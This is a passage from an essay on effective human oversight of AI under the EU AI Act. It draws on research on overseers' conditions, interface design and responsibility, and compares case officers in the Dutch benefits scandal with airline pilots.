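A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as two pilots confirm the correct engine lever before shutting an engine down. However, if national or EU lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate for police or border authorities, they can waive it, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

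The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. The Dutch officers' complaints might have triggered this duty, at least where they concerned the model and not the law behind it.

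These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the European Commission, the rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

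The two articles cover four of the five enabling conditions quite well, but they do not mention time. An authority could appoint a competent, well-trained officer with full power to override the score, then give her 300 files a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but an explicit requirement in the Act would be better. The articles also do not deal with a harsh law behind the system. An officer who may override a score still has to reclaim the money if the benefits law requires it.

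### When is oversight effective?

The Act requires oversight to be effective without defining the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight is mainly for reducing risk. On their account, a person's oversight is effective if she meets four conditions:

1. *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
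2. *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
3. *Self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders, may lack this.
4. *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

| Condition | A well-supported pilot | A Dutch case officer |
|---|---|---|
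| Causal power | Has working controls, the authority to use them and enough time | Could decide whether to accuse someone, but could not refuse a review or soften the law |
| Epistemic access | Has instruments, manuals and training that reveal what the automation is doing | Had the applicant's file and a score without reasons |
| Self-control | Is rested, and involved enough to stay alert | Unknown |
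| Fitting intentions | Wants everyone on board to arrive safely | Often wanted to help families, but worked for an authority that needed their repayments |

The four conditions do not include time and skill, which Sterz and colleagues treat as factors that make the conditions easier or harder to meet. That works well for a case officer, but a pilot may have a working control, know what to do, and still fail because she has only three seconds or has not flown by hand for a year. For her, listing time and skill separately is more useful.

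The fourth condition, however, is a useful addition. A designer can give a pilot everything she needs to fly safely, but this does not help if the pilot intends to crash, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Less extreme conflicts are more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interviews and make sure the selection software is fair. If she can correct an unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two roles conflict. The Act's articles on oversight barely address such conflicts.

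Sterz and colleagues also claim that the first three conditions are equivalent to moral responsibility. This claim needs a qualification, because ignorance does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. An officer who never reads the instructions may oversee the system ineffectively and still be to blame.

Their list of things that help and hinder oversight is more practical. It includes showing people the system's errors in training, before they have to catch them at work, and letting people form their own view before they see the system's output, because a high risk score makes them notice the evidence that fits it. The tax authority could easily have hidden the scores and mixed some randomly chosen applications in with the flagged ones. The officers would then have judged each file on its contents, and the authority would have learned whether the model found mistakes any better than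 chance.

Accountability is also on their list, but it can backfire. An officer who has to write a report every time she overrides the system, but never when she agrees with it, may stop overriding it.

### What overseers need from their screens

Cedric Faas, who led the drone experiment, has also studied what it is like to oversee AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people who had experience grading tests in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, they designed a better interface on paper.

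Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this and that it added to their work. Some felt frustrated or useless. One, who had concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about only ever taking points away from students. They were happier with narrower aims, such as making sure that no student failed because of an AI mistake.

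The participants wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would have tempted them to regrade everything. Other designs sorted the answers by type or showed how certain the AI was. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on work design to derive twelve considerations for designers, such as giving overseers feedback on the effects of their work. The workshops are a good source of ideas, but they did not measure whether any of the designs would help people catch more errors.

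Twenty minutes is also too short to show whether people can keep up such work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on what it should have done differently. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave them four questionnaires.

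The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive. What bothered them most was that they did not know whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months, they had none on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of the comments' quality before students were exposed to any changes. In week nine, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, and added five features to the interface:

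- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors;
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- a way to send messages to students.

The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. All but one felt more competent at the task afterwards, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions about any one feature. Still, the main complaint is easy to believe, since no interface can show people the effects of their comments if there are none.

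The tutors also noticed that they were contradicting each other and sometimes themselves, for example by criticising the assistant in one conversation for the opposite of what they had criticised in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface could not fix this, because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. An interface can display a standard and reveal where tutors disagree about it, but the teaching team or the provider has to choose the standard. The enabling conditions therefore include knowledge of the goal. A person has to know what X is to see to it that X comes about, and the organisation that gives her the task has a duty to tell her.

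### Is control the right aim?

Much of this discussion assumes that an overseer should have control of the system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Anthony Longo's paper on robot swarms, argues that this is the wrong aim. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Many accounts of responsibility require an operator who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation.
2. Nobody can do this while supervising a swarm of drones through a display that has already filtered and ranked the information.
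3. If we insist on control anyway, we will either blame operators for things they could not control or conclude that "the system did it".
4. People can be responsible without such control if they generally recognise the relevant reasons, respond appropriately in their role, and answer for their conduct over time.
5. Organisations should therefore sustain people's capacity to respond, and not try to keep each operator in control.

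The fourth step comes from the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agency to taking part in traffic. An experienced driver brakes for a child without first deliberating, and we still hold her responsible for how she drives.

Longo's practical proposals are sensible. Displays should show operators conflicting evidence and their current role. Logs should record the operator's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Reviews after an incident should distinguish between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. The Dutch officers who complained belong in the last group, and their managers should have treated their complaints as evidence about the rule.

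He also warns that when organisations turn a principle like human control into checklists and logs, they may have control only on paper. This could easily happen under the AI Act. A deployer might keep a certificate for every overseer and a record of every click, while the overseers approve whatever the system suggests.

The first step is less convincing. One of the accounts Longo criticises is Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control. As he describes it later in the paper, that theory requires that the system respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons ("tracking"), and that at least one person involved in its design or use understand what it can do and their own role in its effects ("tracing"). It does not require anyone to intervene constantly. The Dutch model would have failed the tracking condition however attentive the officers were, because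 it responded to people's nationality and income.

A capacity to respond is also of little use if the response changes nothing. The Dutch officers recognised the relevant reasons and did what their role allowed, and families still lost their money. Someone needed the power to suspend the model or change the rule, though not necessarily the officer handling the file. Longo is right that we should not expect every operator to have that power, but an organisation that sustains its operators' capacity to respond must include someone who can act on what they report, so it still needs control at some level. Longo's conclusion is itself a claim about meta-task responsibility, because it concerns what organisations must do so that operators can act responsibly.

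### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

Pilots have several advantages over people who oversee algorithms. They are licensed and must pass regular checks to keep flying, and the law gives a captain final authority over the flight. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require a licence, and their authority comes from the deployer. An officer whose employer wants her to approve more files has less protection than a captain who refuses to take off.

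Training is harder to arrange too. An airline can simulate an engine fire because everyone agrees on what an engine fire is and roughly what the crew should do. An authority can prepare practice files for case officers that contain some mistakes, but experts may disagree about whether a parent's mistake was careless or dishonest, just as the tutors disagreed about what made a good answer. Before it can train its officers, the authority has to settle such questions or tell them which ones it is leaving to their judgement.

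Pilots also get much better feedback. A pilot who levels off too late feels a hard landing at once. A case officer who wrongly accuses a family may never hear what happened to them, and an applicant who wrongly receives money has no reason to complain. The authority can fill some of this gap by telling officers how appeals against their decisions turned out and having someone recheck a random sample of approvals.

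Finally, a pilot who makes a serious mistake may die with her passengers, whereas an officer's mistake does not put the officer in danger. Officers should not have a similar personal stake, however. An officer deciding on someone's benefits needs to be impartial, so, like a judge, she should not gain or lose from her decision. She also needs to answer for it. An authority that has to fund its enforcement from repayments has a stake too, but it profits when its officers are harsh.

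A pilot approaching a runway has to act on what she knows, while a decision about benefits can usually wait a few days. A benefits authority therefore has less excuse than an airline for making people rely on information they cannot check. It can let an officer set a doubtful file aside, call the family and ask about the missing signature.
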